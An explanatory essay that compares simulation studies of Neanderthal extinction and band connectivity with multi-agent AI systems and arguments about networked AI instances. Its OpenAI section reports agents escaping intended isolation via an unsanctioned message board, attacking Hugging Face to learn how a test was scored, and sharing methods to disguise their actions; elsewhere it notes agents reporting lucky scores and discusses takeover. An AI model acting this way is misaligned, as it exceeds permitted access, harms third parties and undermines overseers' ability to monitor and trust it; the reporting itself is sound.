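Only a few sites have produced Neanderthal genomes, so researchers have used computer models to estimate which groups could have reached each other in the rest of Europe. Burke and colleagues mapped where Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* could have lived and found that the areas suited to *Homo sapiens* were better connected. A team led from the University of Cantabria simulated bands across Europe, and a team in Cologne simulated Iberia. All three teams concluded that climate alone probably did not wipe out the Neanderthals, but they disagree about the part *Homo sapiens* played.

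### From archaeological sites to a map of links

Ecologists predict where a species could live from the places where people have observed it. Burke and colleagues did this for Europe between 60,000 and 35,000 years ago, using archaeological sites as the observations. They built four habitat models, covering Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* separately in cold and milder phases. The models also included geography and measures of how much the climate varied. According to St-Cyr-Leroux's *Why did the Neanderthals disappear?* (2026), a press release from the Université de Montréal, this variability affected people more than the actual temperature or rainfall did. *Anatomically modern human dispersals into Europe during MIS 3* (2024), which presented an earlier model of Aurignacian habitat, also found that climate variability influenced where people went.

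The team then looked for "core" regions, which had to be large and productive enough to support a stable population. They estimated the necessary size from better-documented hunter-gatherers, whose local groups of 25 to 50 people typically use about 2,500 square kilometres in a year. At those densities, even a maximal band of 175 people, Wobst's lowest estimate, would need between 8,750 and 17,500 square kilometres.

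Finally, Burke and colleagues drew links between the regions, marking the best links separately from those that simply joined neighbours. A link means people could have travelled between two regions. The maps don't simulate births, movement or deaths, so they can't show that better links helped anyone survive. To argue that they did, Burke and colleagues rely on the idea that connected groups help each other in bad years, as Ju/'hoansi gift partners did.

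### West and southeast

*Homo sapiens* had relatively more suitable habitat in the milder phases. The best regions for both species, and the links between those regions, shifted as the climate changed. But both species always had some very suitable habitat left, so Burke and colleagues reject climate stress as a sufficient cause. Populations could have survived the worst phases in southwestern Europe and spread again when conditions improved. For Neanderthals, southern Iberia was another such refuge.

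The regions suited to *Homo sapiens* were more closely linked than the Neanderthal regions, which formed a western group and an eastern one. IFLScience reports that many of the *Homo sapiens* regions lay along southern coastal routes. In a passage quoted by ScienceAlert, the team describes Neanderthals in western and southeastern Europe as "only tenuously connected" because they lived so far apart. Neanderthal regions in the Balkans and southern Italy were also far apart. The team suggests that Neanderthals there were more vulnerable to chance events and small numbers, and that *Homo sapiens* may have absorbed some of them through interbreeding.

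Neanderthals in the west were better connected, but some of their core regions overlapped with those of *Homo sapiens*. Burke and colleagues think *Homo sapiens* may have contributed more directly to the Neanderthals' disappearance there. The two species' ranges overlapped by no more than 5% at any time, and they preferred slightly different habitats, so the team doubts that competition for resources was the main cause overall. Even a small overlap could have mattered, though, if Neanderthals lost the places where they recovered after bad periods.

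The paper concludes that climate, geography, demography and contact between the species all played a part, and that their relative importance varied by region. Some news reports reduced this to a story about friendship. Vice's *Researchers Have a Wild New Theory About Why Neanderthals Went Extinct* called Neanderthals "essentially a bunch of loners" with no neighbours to trade with, although Burke had said that they too had networks between regions. IFLScience wrote that connections "proved decisive" in hard times. The press release encouraged such readings by ending with a lesson about how much people today depend on their connections. Sahlins and Osborne (2026) discuss how often modern fears shape accounts of Neanderthal extinction in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*.

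In the maps, the advantage of *Homo sapiens* also comes from the land it preferred. If its best regions happened to lie closer together, its bands could have kept in touch more easily without being any more sociable than Neanderthal bands.

### How newcomers could cause extinction without an advantage

Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo (2026) used an agent-based model, which follows individual people or groups as they move, reproduce and die, in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*. They released the paper as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Science Advances* in November 2026.

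The team first estimated how many people the land could support. According to RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*, they combined climate simulations with records of animal remains to make estimates at 1,000-year intervals from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago. The estimates accounted for plant growth, the total weight of plant-eating animals and pressure from other predators. The team then simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* under many conditions.

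When only the environment changed, Neanderthals disappeared from some regions and their range shrank towards the west and south, but they rarely died out completely. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* made extinction more likely, even when the newcomers had no built-in advantage. Neanderthals had to spread back into lost territory after each bad period. They could not do so if other people already lived there, so a temporary retreat could become permanent. Kolodny and Feldman found that chance and continued migration could produce a similar result.

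Connectivity was the main factor in the stability of both species' populations. *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* (Rueda, 2026) reports that Neanderthal groups separated by longer distances were more vulnerable, while groups closer together or more mobile could exchange members and recover. Neanderthals died out in 16% of the simulations in which they ranged widely from their camps, and much more often when they did not.

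The number of *Homo sapiens* seems to have mattered even more. Rueda reports that Neanderthals died out in only 2% of simulations in which the *Homo sapiens* population stayed low. According to Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026), the team used a classification tree to group the simulations by the conditions that best predicted the outcome. Neanderthals died out in 98.2% of the 12,982 simulations in one branch of the tree. The two figures are compatible if that branch consists of simulations with larger *Homo sapiens* populations, as the article's subtitle suggests.

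Neanderthals therefore died out in at least 82% of all the simulations, so the 16% figure for mobile Neanderthals can apply to at most about a fifth of them. Mobility helped under some conditions, but it may not have been enough once *Homo sapiens* became numerous. These percentages depend on how many simulations the team ran under each set of conditions, so none of them is the probability that Neanderthals would really have died out.

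The model supports the claim that networks help small populations survive, but because connectivity stabilised both species, it does not show that *Homo sapiens* had better networks.

### Iberia without an invasion

In *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025) simulated Iberia between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago. They compared the climate at known sites with the climate elsewhere to give each 20 km square a habitat score from 0 to 1 for Neanderthals and another for *Homo sapiens*. They used 99 Neanderthal sites in Iberia and 66 early Aurignacian sites from Iberia and part of France.

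Multiplying a square's score by a maximum population density gives the density that the square can support, ρ꜀. The actual density, ρ, then changes over time according to

dρ/dt = *r*ρ(1 − ρ/ρ꜀)

where *r* is the growth rate. A small population grows at nearly the full rate, and growth stops when the square is full. But if density falls so low that people struggle to find partners, *r* becomes negative and the population shrinks even where food is plentiful.

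Nobody knows the maximum population density or growth rate of Neanderthals, so Shao and colleagues tried three combinations of values and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each, with small variations.

| Maximum people per 100 km² | Growth rate per year | What happened to the Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | Survived both severe cold periods, with roughly 2,000–3,000 people |
| 2 | 2% | Survived both, with roughly 500–1,500 people |
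| 1 | 1% | About 100 people in coastal refuges; died out in 10% of runs and fell below 50 people in 60% |

The first combination matched the distribution of Neanderthal sites best, but Shao and colleagues think the real values lie between the second and third, because a population as resilient as the first produces should not have died out. They are using the extinction to choose the settings, so the simulation can't independently explain it. They suggest that Neanderthal numbers were already falling before the worst of the cold, which then sped up the decline until Neanderthals could no longer find partners. The simulation doesn't explain why the earlier decline would have happened.

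These survival tests did not include *Homo sapiens*. In a separate simulation with both species, the team assumed only weak interaction between them. A small Neanderthal population remained when *Homo sapiens* arrived, and the two could interbreed with a probability of 1%. People of mixed ancestry came to make up 2–6% of the population, though there is no evidence yet of interbreeding in Iberia. Shao and colleagues conclude that it would be wrong to blame the extinction on *Homo sapiens* alone, but their assumptions gave the newcomers little opportunity to cause it. The study is therefore a useful test of the effects of climate but a weak test of the Cantabrian team's claim about *Homo sapiens*.

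The simulation raises doubts about connectivity as a general explanation. Even with the least favourable settings, isolated groups on the coast usually lasted for thousands of years because their habitat remained fairly stable. *Homo sapiens* was also no hardier than the Neanderthals in the simulation. When the climate turned cold about 41,000 years ago, its population fell by almost half, while theirs fell by about 40%.

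### Suitable land and the people who lived there

Good habitat may have been empty. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed about the same or grew while their population fell. If nobody lived in two neighbouring regions, a link between them on a map does not represent contact between people.

People also lived in places that models rate as poor. *The ecological niche and distribution of Neanderthals during the Last Interglacial*, which covers a much earlier warm period, scored the Mediterranean coasts highest. Most Neanderthal sites at the northern and eastern edges of the range, including those in Germany, Slovakia and Hungary, scored low. Travellers could also have crossed poor land. In *Agent-based simulations reveal the possibility of multiple rapid northern routes*, simulated Neanderthals followed river valleys from eastern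 Europe to the Altai. A map based mainly on core regions could miss such routes.

The distribution of known sites is another problem. If archaeologists have dug less in the Balkans than in southwestern France, a model may show fewer suitable areas in the Balkans and make those areas look more isolated than they were. Shao and colleagues counted all the sites in a square as one, which keeps heavily excavated places from dominating the results but doesn't correct for undiscovered sites. A single site can also change the outcome. When they added Lapa do Picareiro, a Portuguese cave with fewer than 50 relevant stone tools and disputed dates, simulated *Homo sapiens* reached Portugal's west coast by about 40,000 years ago.

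Burke and colleagues also used Aurignacian sites to represent *Homo sapiens*. This leaves out earlier groups such as the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň, who were few and isolated. Most of the Aurignacian came after the Neanderthals had disappeared, so they were partly comparing Neanderthals with later, more successful settlers.

The figures for band and territory size come from recent foragers, and *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* notes that applying them to prehistoric people is controversial. If a Neanderthal band needed 5,000 square kilometres instead of 2,500, a region with room for six bands would have held only three. Some core regions might then have been too small to count as core.

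### What could prove the models wrong

Burke and colleagues' map implies that late Neanderthals in southeastern Europe had fewer partners to choose from than those in the west. Genomes from the Balkans and southern Italy could test this. The closest evidence so far does not fit well, since the woman from Vindija, in Croatia, shows less sign of isolation than the Neanderthals of El Sidrón, in the supposedly better-connected west. Several more sites like these would overturn the continent-wide pattern, but two are not enough.

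Stone could provide a separate test. If Neanderthal sites in the Balkans regularly contained stone from the far side of a supposed gap, people must have crossed the gap or traded across it. A lack of such stone would be harder to interpret, because people can visit each other and marry without carrying stone.

If connections helped Neanderthals last longer, better dates should show that they survived later in the well-linked parts of Iberia than in the Balkans. The Cantabrian team's explanation also requires *Homo sapiens* to have arrived before the Neanderthals disappeared. Shao and colleagues report that Neanderthals had probably abandoned most of their roughly 100 known Iberian sites before 45,000 years ago, whereas Aurignacian people arrived about 42,000 years ago. About a dozen sites may be younger than that, so some Neanderthals could have met the newcomers. But *Homo sapiens* can't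 have caused the earlier decline in Iberia unless it arrived there well before the first known Aurignacian sites.

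## Teams of AI agents and what they gain by sharing

Nobody can recover what one Ice Age band told another, but computers can store nearly every message that AI agents exchange. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running programs and searching files. Developers can run hundreds of instances of one model at once. Two large groups of agents left detailed records in 2026. One group worked for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and searched DNA databases. The other worked at OpenAI, which had meant to isolate its agents from one another.

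### Messages, files and weights

All instances of a model start with the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. What an instance learns while working is held in its context, the text it is currently working with, and normally disappears when the run ends. Other instances can benefit from it if the first instance passes it on or the developer trains on it.

| Route | Who benefits | When |
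|---|---|---|
| Messages | Instances that are running and receive them | While the agents work |
| Common files or memory | Any instance with access, including later ones | While the agents work, and for as long as the file exists |
| Training that changes the weights | Every copy of the new weights | Only after a new training run |

Messages and files contain only what an agent wrote down, and each recipient must use computation to read them. A developer might instead collect records of work by thousands of instances and train the model on the successful ones. Later copies then start with whatever the model learned and don't need to read the records. But copies already running keep their old weights, and one useful discovery among millions of documents may have little effect on the new weights.

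Having the same weights also makes instances likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Even without seeing each other's results, they could therefore converge on a single line of work, as Derex and Boyd's fully connected students did.

### One agent or several at the same cost

A team of ten agents usually uses more computation than one agent, so a higher score alone does not show that sharing helped. Team designs with similar accuracy can also differ in how much computation they use. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) therefore counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, when it compares six team designs with a single agent.

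A fair comparison also has to account for the gains from repetition alone. In a method called self-consistency, one model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is used. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time, even though the attempts share no information. If all five attempts make the same mistake, voting doesn't help.

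*PACE* (2026) reanalyses comparisons that matched or audited costs. In one set, teams beat a single-agent attempt in 42% of comparisons, but beat self-consistency in only 25%. On average, they scored 4.1 percentage points lower than self-consistency. That figure is biased against the teams, because the published single-agent scores were the best of several. In one exception, two team designs did better than self-consistency at comparable cost. Debate, in which agents criticise each other's answers, gained 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, which merges several agents' answers, gained 2.7.

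Teams have particular trouble when each step depends on the one before. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested questions that require a chain of facts, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. It gave one agent and several kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. In all three model families tested, the single agent consistently matched or beat the teams.

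The paper's explanation uses a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *A* be the correct answer, *X* the evidence that one agent has read, and *M* the message it writes to the next agent. If the next agent sees only the message, then

I(*A*; *M*) ≤ I(*A*; *X*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence did, and it may contain less. If each of four handovers has a 95% chance of preserving everything the next agent needs, the whole chain succeeds only 81% of the time. An early mistake can also mislead every agent after it.

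The inequality concerns the information available, so it does not prove that one agent will always do better. A real model may overlook facts when it has too much to read, and a team could then gain by giving each agent a smaller share of the reading. The models tested, which included Gemini 2.5, date from 2025 and were much less capable than the agents in the two large cases of 2026.

Multi-hop questions are close to the worst case for a team, while searching a thousand documents for a rare error is close to the best, because each agent can read its own share and report only what it finds. Ten agents could finish in about a tenth of the time, though the total work would be roughly the same. Similarly, larger populations in Moser and Smaldino's simulations finished sooner but did not need fewer attempts.

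### The search for a new enzyme system

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a task of this kind, Anthropic's DNA search for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents one brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

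One report described an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or determined what the system does.

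The discovery came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see repeats "by eye", then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues trace the agent's recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so any copy could presumably have noticed the pattern.

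The team mainly gave the model more chances to look in the right place. Suppose each session had a 1 in 500 chance of noticing something like this. The chance that at least one of 949 sessions would do so is

1 − (499/500)^949 ≈ 85%

The sessions could achieve this without exchanging any messages, and one agent could have the same chance by running 949 sessions in sequence. At 100 tokens a second, the 215.6 million tokens would take 25 days. The real time would be shorter because models read faster than they write, but running sessions in parallel clearly saved time. Sharing may have helped in other ways, since agents reviewed one another's work and could follow up findings with new tasks. The search had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much these exchanges added.

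Other researchers soon questioned whether the system was new. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that some say they had studied the same structures since 2022. According to Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. His team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

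If Anthropic had trained Claude on the Copenhagen conversations, the finding could have reached all 949 sessions through the weights. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, as reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Two groups looking for unusual reverse transcriptases could also have found the same system independently. In that case, the agents would have less claim to a new discovery, but they would still have noticed the repeats for themselves.

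It is harder to tell how much the agents relied on human guidance. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic says that the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". But the scientists had already chosen the database and the type of enzyme, which narrowed the search considerably. The session record shows that an agent spotted the repeats, but not how much people's earlier knowledge of the field influenced the brief.

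### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. It intended each agent to work alone, but many found a way to communicate. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

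Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

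Information could spread quickly. On 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face. After another agent confirmed it and posted the result, hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly. But only about 7% of the agents whose records the investigators studied used a method for disguising their actions that was also shared on the board.

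The agents also organised their work. About ten hours after the board began, the founder gave its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the founder was running out of computing budget and the newcomer had more. During its active periods, the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the newcomer. The agents adopted conventions for claiming jobs and stopping one another from interfering with shared equipment, but they still duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

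Some of their experiments needed more than one agent. An agent might risk failing its own task to obtain information for the others, or arrange for information to reach the board after its run had ended. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They also warn that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Their evidence covers most but not all of the activity, and to analyse it they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

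A mistaken belief spread along with the useful findings. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce a passing answer to any of the tasks. But from reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answer. They spent days trying to get round this check and warned new arrivals about it, although Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented it. Many agents might have made the same mistake alone, since most were copies of one model and could read the same paper. The board gave them a common plan based on the mistake, and they never found the general solution they were looking for during the period investigated.

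The written record did not keep the project going by itself. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and activity dropped sharply. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring problem. Messages on the board could outlast an agent's memory, but other agents still had to read them and decide what to do next.

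The board may also have been connected to training. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May. If training rewarded runs that benefited from a board, later copies could have become more inclined to look for one, even without access to the old messages. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, so this is only a possibility.

### Do improvements accumulate?

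Cumulative culture requires later agents to build on earlier work, not just exchange findings quickly, until the group can do something that one agent could not have done with the same computing budget. A proper test would therefore run for many rounds and compare a group with a shared record, an equally large group without one, and a single agent that can keep its own notes.

The message board fits part of this description. Over about five days, the agents developed increasingly sophisticated methods for disguising their actions and posted them for others to use. But there was no comparison group, and five days of work on one problem can't show whether improvements would have continued.

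*TerraLingua* (2026) studied the question in an artificial society of agents run by language models. The agents could leave behind artefacts for others to find and extend. In some runs, they built long lineages of artefacts, with later ones extending earlier ones, and formed institutions and systems of government. This happened when environmental pressure, limits on the agents' cognition and shared artefacts reinforced one another. Under other conditions, the societies collapsed or stopped developing. Having more agents, or more intelligent or creative ones, was not enough by itself.

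Cognitive limits play a similar role in the 2025 model of human groups, in which limited memory led people to form more outside ties. But in a long line of artefacts, the later ones are not necessarily better. To show improvement, researchers would need a task with a measurable result, such as the remedy game that Derex and Boyd gave their students.

*GlossoGen* (2026) tested whether agents could pass on languages that other agents had invented. Only sufficiently strong models could develop a language, but new agents and weaker models could learn many of the languages. The paper concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. Accurate copying is certainly one of them, since in Henrich's model a skill disappears when copying losses are too large. The experiment also shows that a group's weaker members can use something they could not have invented, although it does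 not show that they could improve it.

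## Whether networked AI instances would hold a similar advantage over people

The agent teams of 2026 worked on one problem for a few hours or days. Several writers expect much more from AI instances once millions of them can pool what they learn. One has compared the advantage this would give them to the one that culture gave humans over chimpanzees.

### Who made the argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of machine superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence would do what people do, but faster. A quality superintelligence would do things that people can't do in practice, and a collective one would consist of many smaller minds working together. Bostrom noted that people can copy software as often as they like, and that the copies could share goals and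 perhaps memories. By his definition, a collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform every existing group of minds in many fields.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, and that millions of humans did it together through cultural evolution. He compared this with AI development, where he expected developers to copy a capable AI many times and let the copies share new knowledge.

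The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton describes a more direct kind of pooling. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he explains that thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then average the changes they would make to their weights. If three copies would change one weight by +0.6, 0 and −0.3, all three change it by +0.1 and remain identical. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way. People have to learn from one another by imitation, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

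The Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applies the argument to companies. A firm could run a million copies of its best engineer, duplicate whole teams, and merge what the copies learn into a central model. Patel cites Henrich, who devised the Tasmanian model, for the idea that societies are "collective brains". He expects AI firms to combine huge populations with perfect transfer of knowledge, but is only "25% sure" that his account is roughly right.

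Patel says these advantages have "nothing to do with raw IQ". They are indeed separate from the ability of each AI, so one instance outperforming an expert is not evidence of a network advantage. Some tasks may gain little from extra copies. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* suggests that one such task might be a system's attempt to examine its own goals.

### The Palaeolithic mechanisms applied to AI

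AI instances can easily outnumber the people working on a problem, because a developer can start another copy for the price of running it, whereas a society needs about twenty years to raise an adult. But discoveries may not increase in proportion to the number of researchers. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant informally estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the difficulty of recognising and spreading good work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Either explanation would limit what a million extra researchers could add.

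AI's clearest advantage is in transmission, because copying weights loses nothing. In Henrich's model, a single holder could then preserve any skill. But skill improves in that model only because a few learners happen to surpass their teacher, and exact copies never do. A million copies would improve no faster than one, unless their work gave them different experiences. Messages between instances do lose information. Patel expects future copies to avoid this by exchanging their internal representations directly, but he also suggests that discrete symbols, though not necessarily words, may be better because having to compress a thought can turn it into a useful insight.

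Information can also spread faster among AI instances than among people, though not always as fast as Hinton implies when he says, in remarks published by MIT Sloan, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This describes copies that regularly average their weights during training. Copies working for customers share information more slowly, through messages, files and retraining. Fast spread also has a drawback, since the fully connected populations in the medicine simulations settled on one line of work too early.

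AI instances can get much more help than people after a hardware failure. Hinton calls digital models "immortal" because another computer can run the same weights if the first one breaks. But a flaw in the weights affects every copy, much as a drought affects every camp in a district, so no copy can help the others.

People probably make more varied attempts than AI instances would, because people differ in upbringing, training and experience. This advantage is larger if the AI instances' attempts are similar to one another.

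### A thousand similar attempts

Suppose 1,000 copies attempt the same problem and their results follow a bell curve. Each result has a part common to all the copies and a part of its own. If the correlation between any two results is *r*, only a share 1 − *r* of the variance differs between copies. The best of 1,000 independent results is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so for correlated results

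expected best = 3.24 × √(1 − *r*)

| Correlation between results | Expected best of 1,000, in standard deviations above average | Independent attempts that would do about as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 56 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 4 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the 1,000 copies do about as well as four independent attempts, and a million would do about as well as ten. People's results also correlate, especially if they trained in the same field, so 1,000 researchers also amount to fewer than 1,000 independent attempts.

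The calculation matters most when every copy works on the same problem in the same way. Copies that think alike can still divide the work by checking different documents, but they will all miss the kinds of error the model can't recognise.

### How alike AI models are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found highly correlated errors in all three datasets it examined. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were of similar size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the analysis allowed for these factors, so better models may provide less variety.

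Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15% when the correlation is 0.77, but by 53% when it is 0.2.

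The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. By that measure, two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same unpredictable events. The human figures also come from different research, which did not use the same 568 questions.

The best-known evidence on whether AI models produce similar ideas comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and a nearly identical prompt. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the models also compared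 time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a fire and many other things. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how the original study measured similarity. Answers to the same question share vocabulary and format, so between 20% and 32% of pairs passed the study's main threshold even when their ideas were different. The study's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so shared vocabulary and format don't explain all of the similarity. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can say how unusual the remaining similarity is. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) does cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers were far more alike than people's.

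### Ways to restore variety

Users can get more varied answers from a model without retraining it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. Agents that can search the web and write their own programs may also take different paths from the same starting point.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Codex and Claude Code on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied. Each agent analysed the same data 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. Codex used methods as varied as those of the human teams. Claude Code used an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of human teams.

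More methods did not always produce more varied results. Of the human teams' statistical models, 19.4% showed a significant positive effect, compared with 3.8% of Claude Code's. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. Giving the agents an anti-immigration outlook alone did not change either agent's conclusions. Some bad instructions could therefore mislead most of the copies that receive them.

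Combining different models can help as well. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups that mixed models produced more varied ideas than groups of one model, though some of the comparisons covered only five topics. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose which models to mix. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, because answers that share a lot of structure compress better together. Across 38 models, pairs that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often. Groups of five chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

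A tenth is a modest gain, and mixing models means giving up some of Hinton's lossless pooling. Copies of one model can average their weights, but models with different designs have to exchange messages or train on each other's output. To get more variety, the people who run them could also keep groups of instances apart for a while before letting them share, as the experiments on partial connectivity suggest.

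### A test of invention

Instances can share an invention only after one of them has made it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models can invent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

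Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI allowed for slower training and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the test. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which let them report lucky scores that could make even a useless method look good.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training but still did not match it. Exposure to the method was evidently not enough for them to carry it out well, so an invention can reach every copy of a model without every copy being able to use it.

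The test covered only one invention and did not include large teams of connected instances. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports on a related task, in which AI agents found training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve the results.

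In that study, each training run took about half an hour and public tests provided a score, so the agents could try many variations quickly. The human comparisons also differed, since the 28 researchers had at most eight hours, while Epoch AI compared its agents with a finished research paper. Agents may therefore be better than people at quickly improving a measurable result but worse at producing some kinds of new method.

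### People have networks and AI too

Neanderthals could use the networks of *Homo sapiens* only if the two groups had contact. People already exchange ideas worldwide, and many use the same AI models that would supposedly outcompete them. If a network of AI instances publishes a discovery, people can build on it. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI instances working alone and people working with AI. A company could still gain a large advantage over everyone else by keeping its best models and their discoveries to itself.

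People may also supply some of the variety that AI lacks. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* describes how human users keep their agents' output novel on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

AI instances depend on chips, electricity and data centres that people own and maintain. People decide how many copies to run, whether the copies may communicate and whether to train models on what they learn. More instances may not speed up every kind of research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points to limited computing power and the need for real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks. For example, a thousand copies can plan a year-long crop trial in an afternoon, but they must still wait a year for the full results.

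AI instances that share weights also share faults. Tieman and Markou cite the attack on Hugging Face, in which few of the agents refused, and warn that near-identical agents "can fail as one". A network of copies could be more dangerous because every copy would have the same bad tendency, and more fragile because a trick that worked against one would work against them all. Developers can also correct all the copies at once if they notice the fault and know how to fix it.

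### From faster learning to taking control

An AI takeover would require more than faster learning. Hinton thinks people would probably be unable to stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control, so he regards preventing that desire as the most urgent research question in AI. Pooling knowledge does not create the desire. Anyone who argues that a takeover is likely therefore has to explain why the instances would seek control, or how people could lose control without the instances seeking it.

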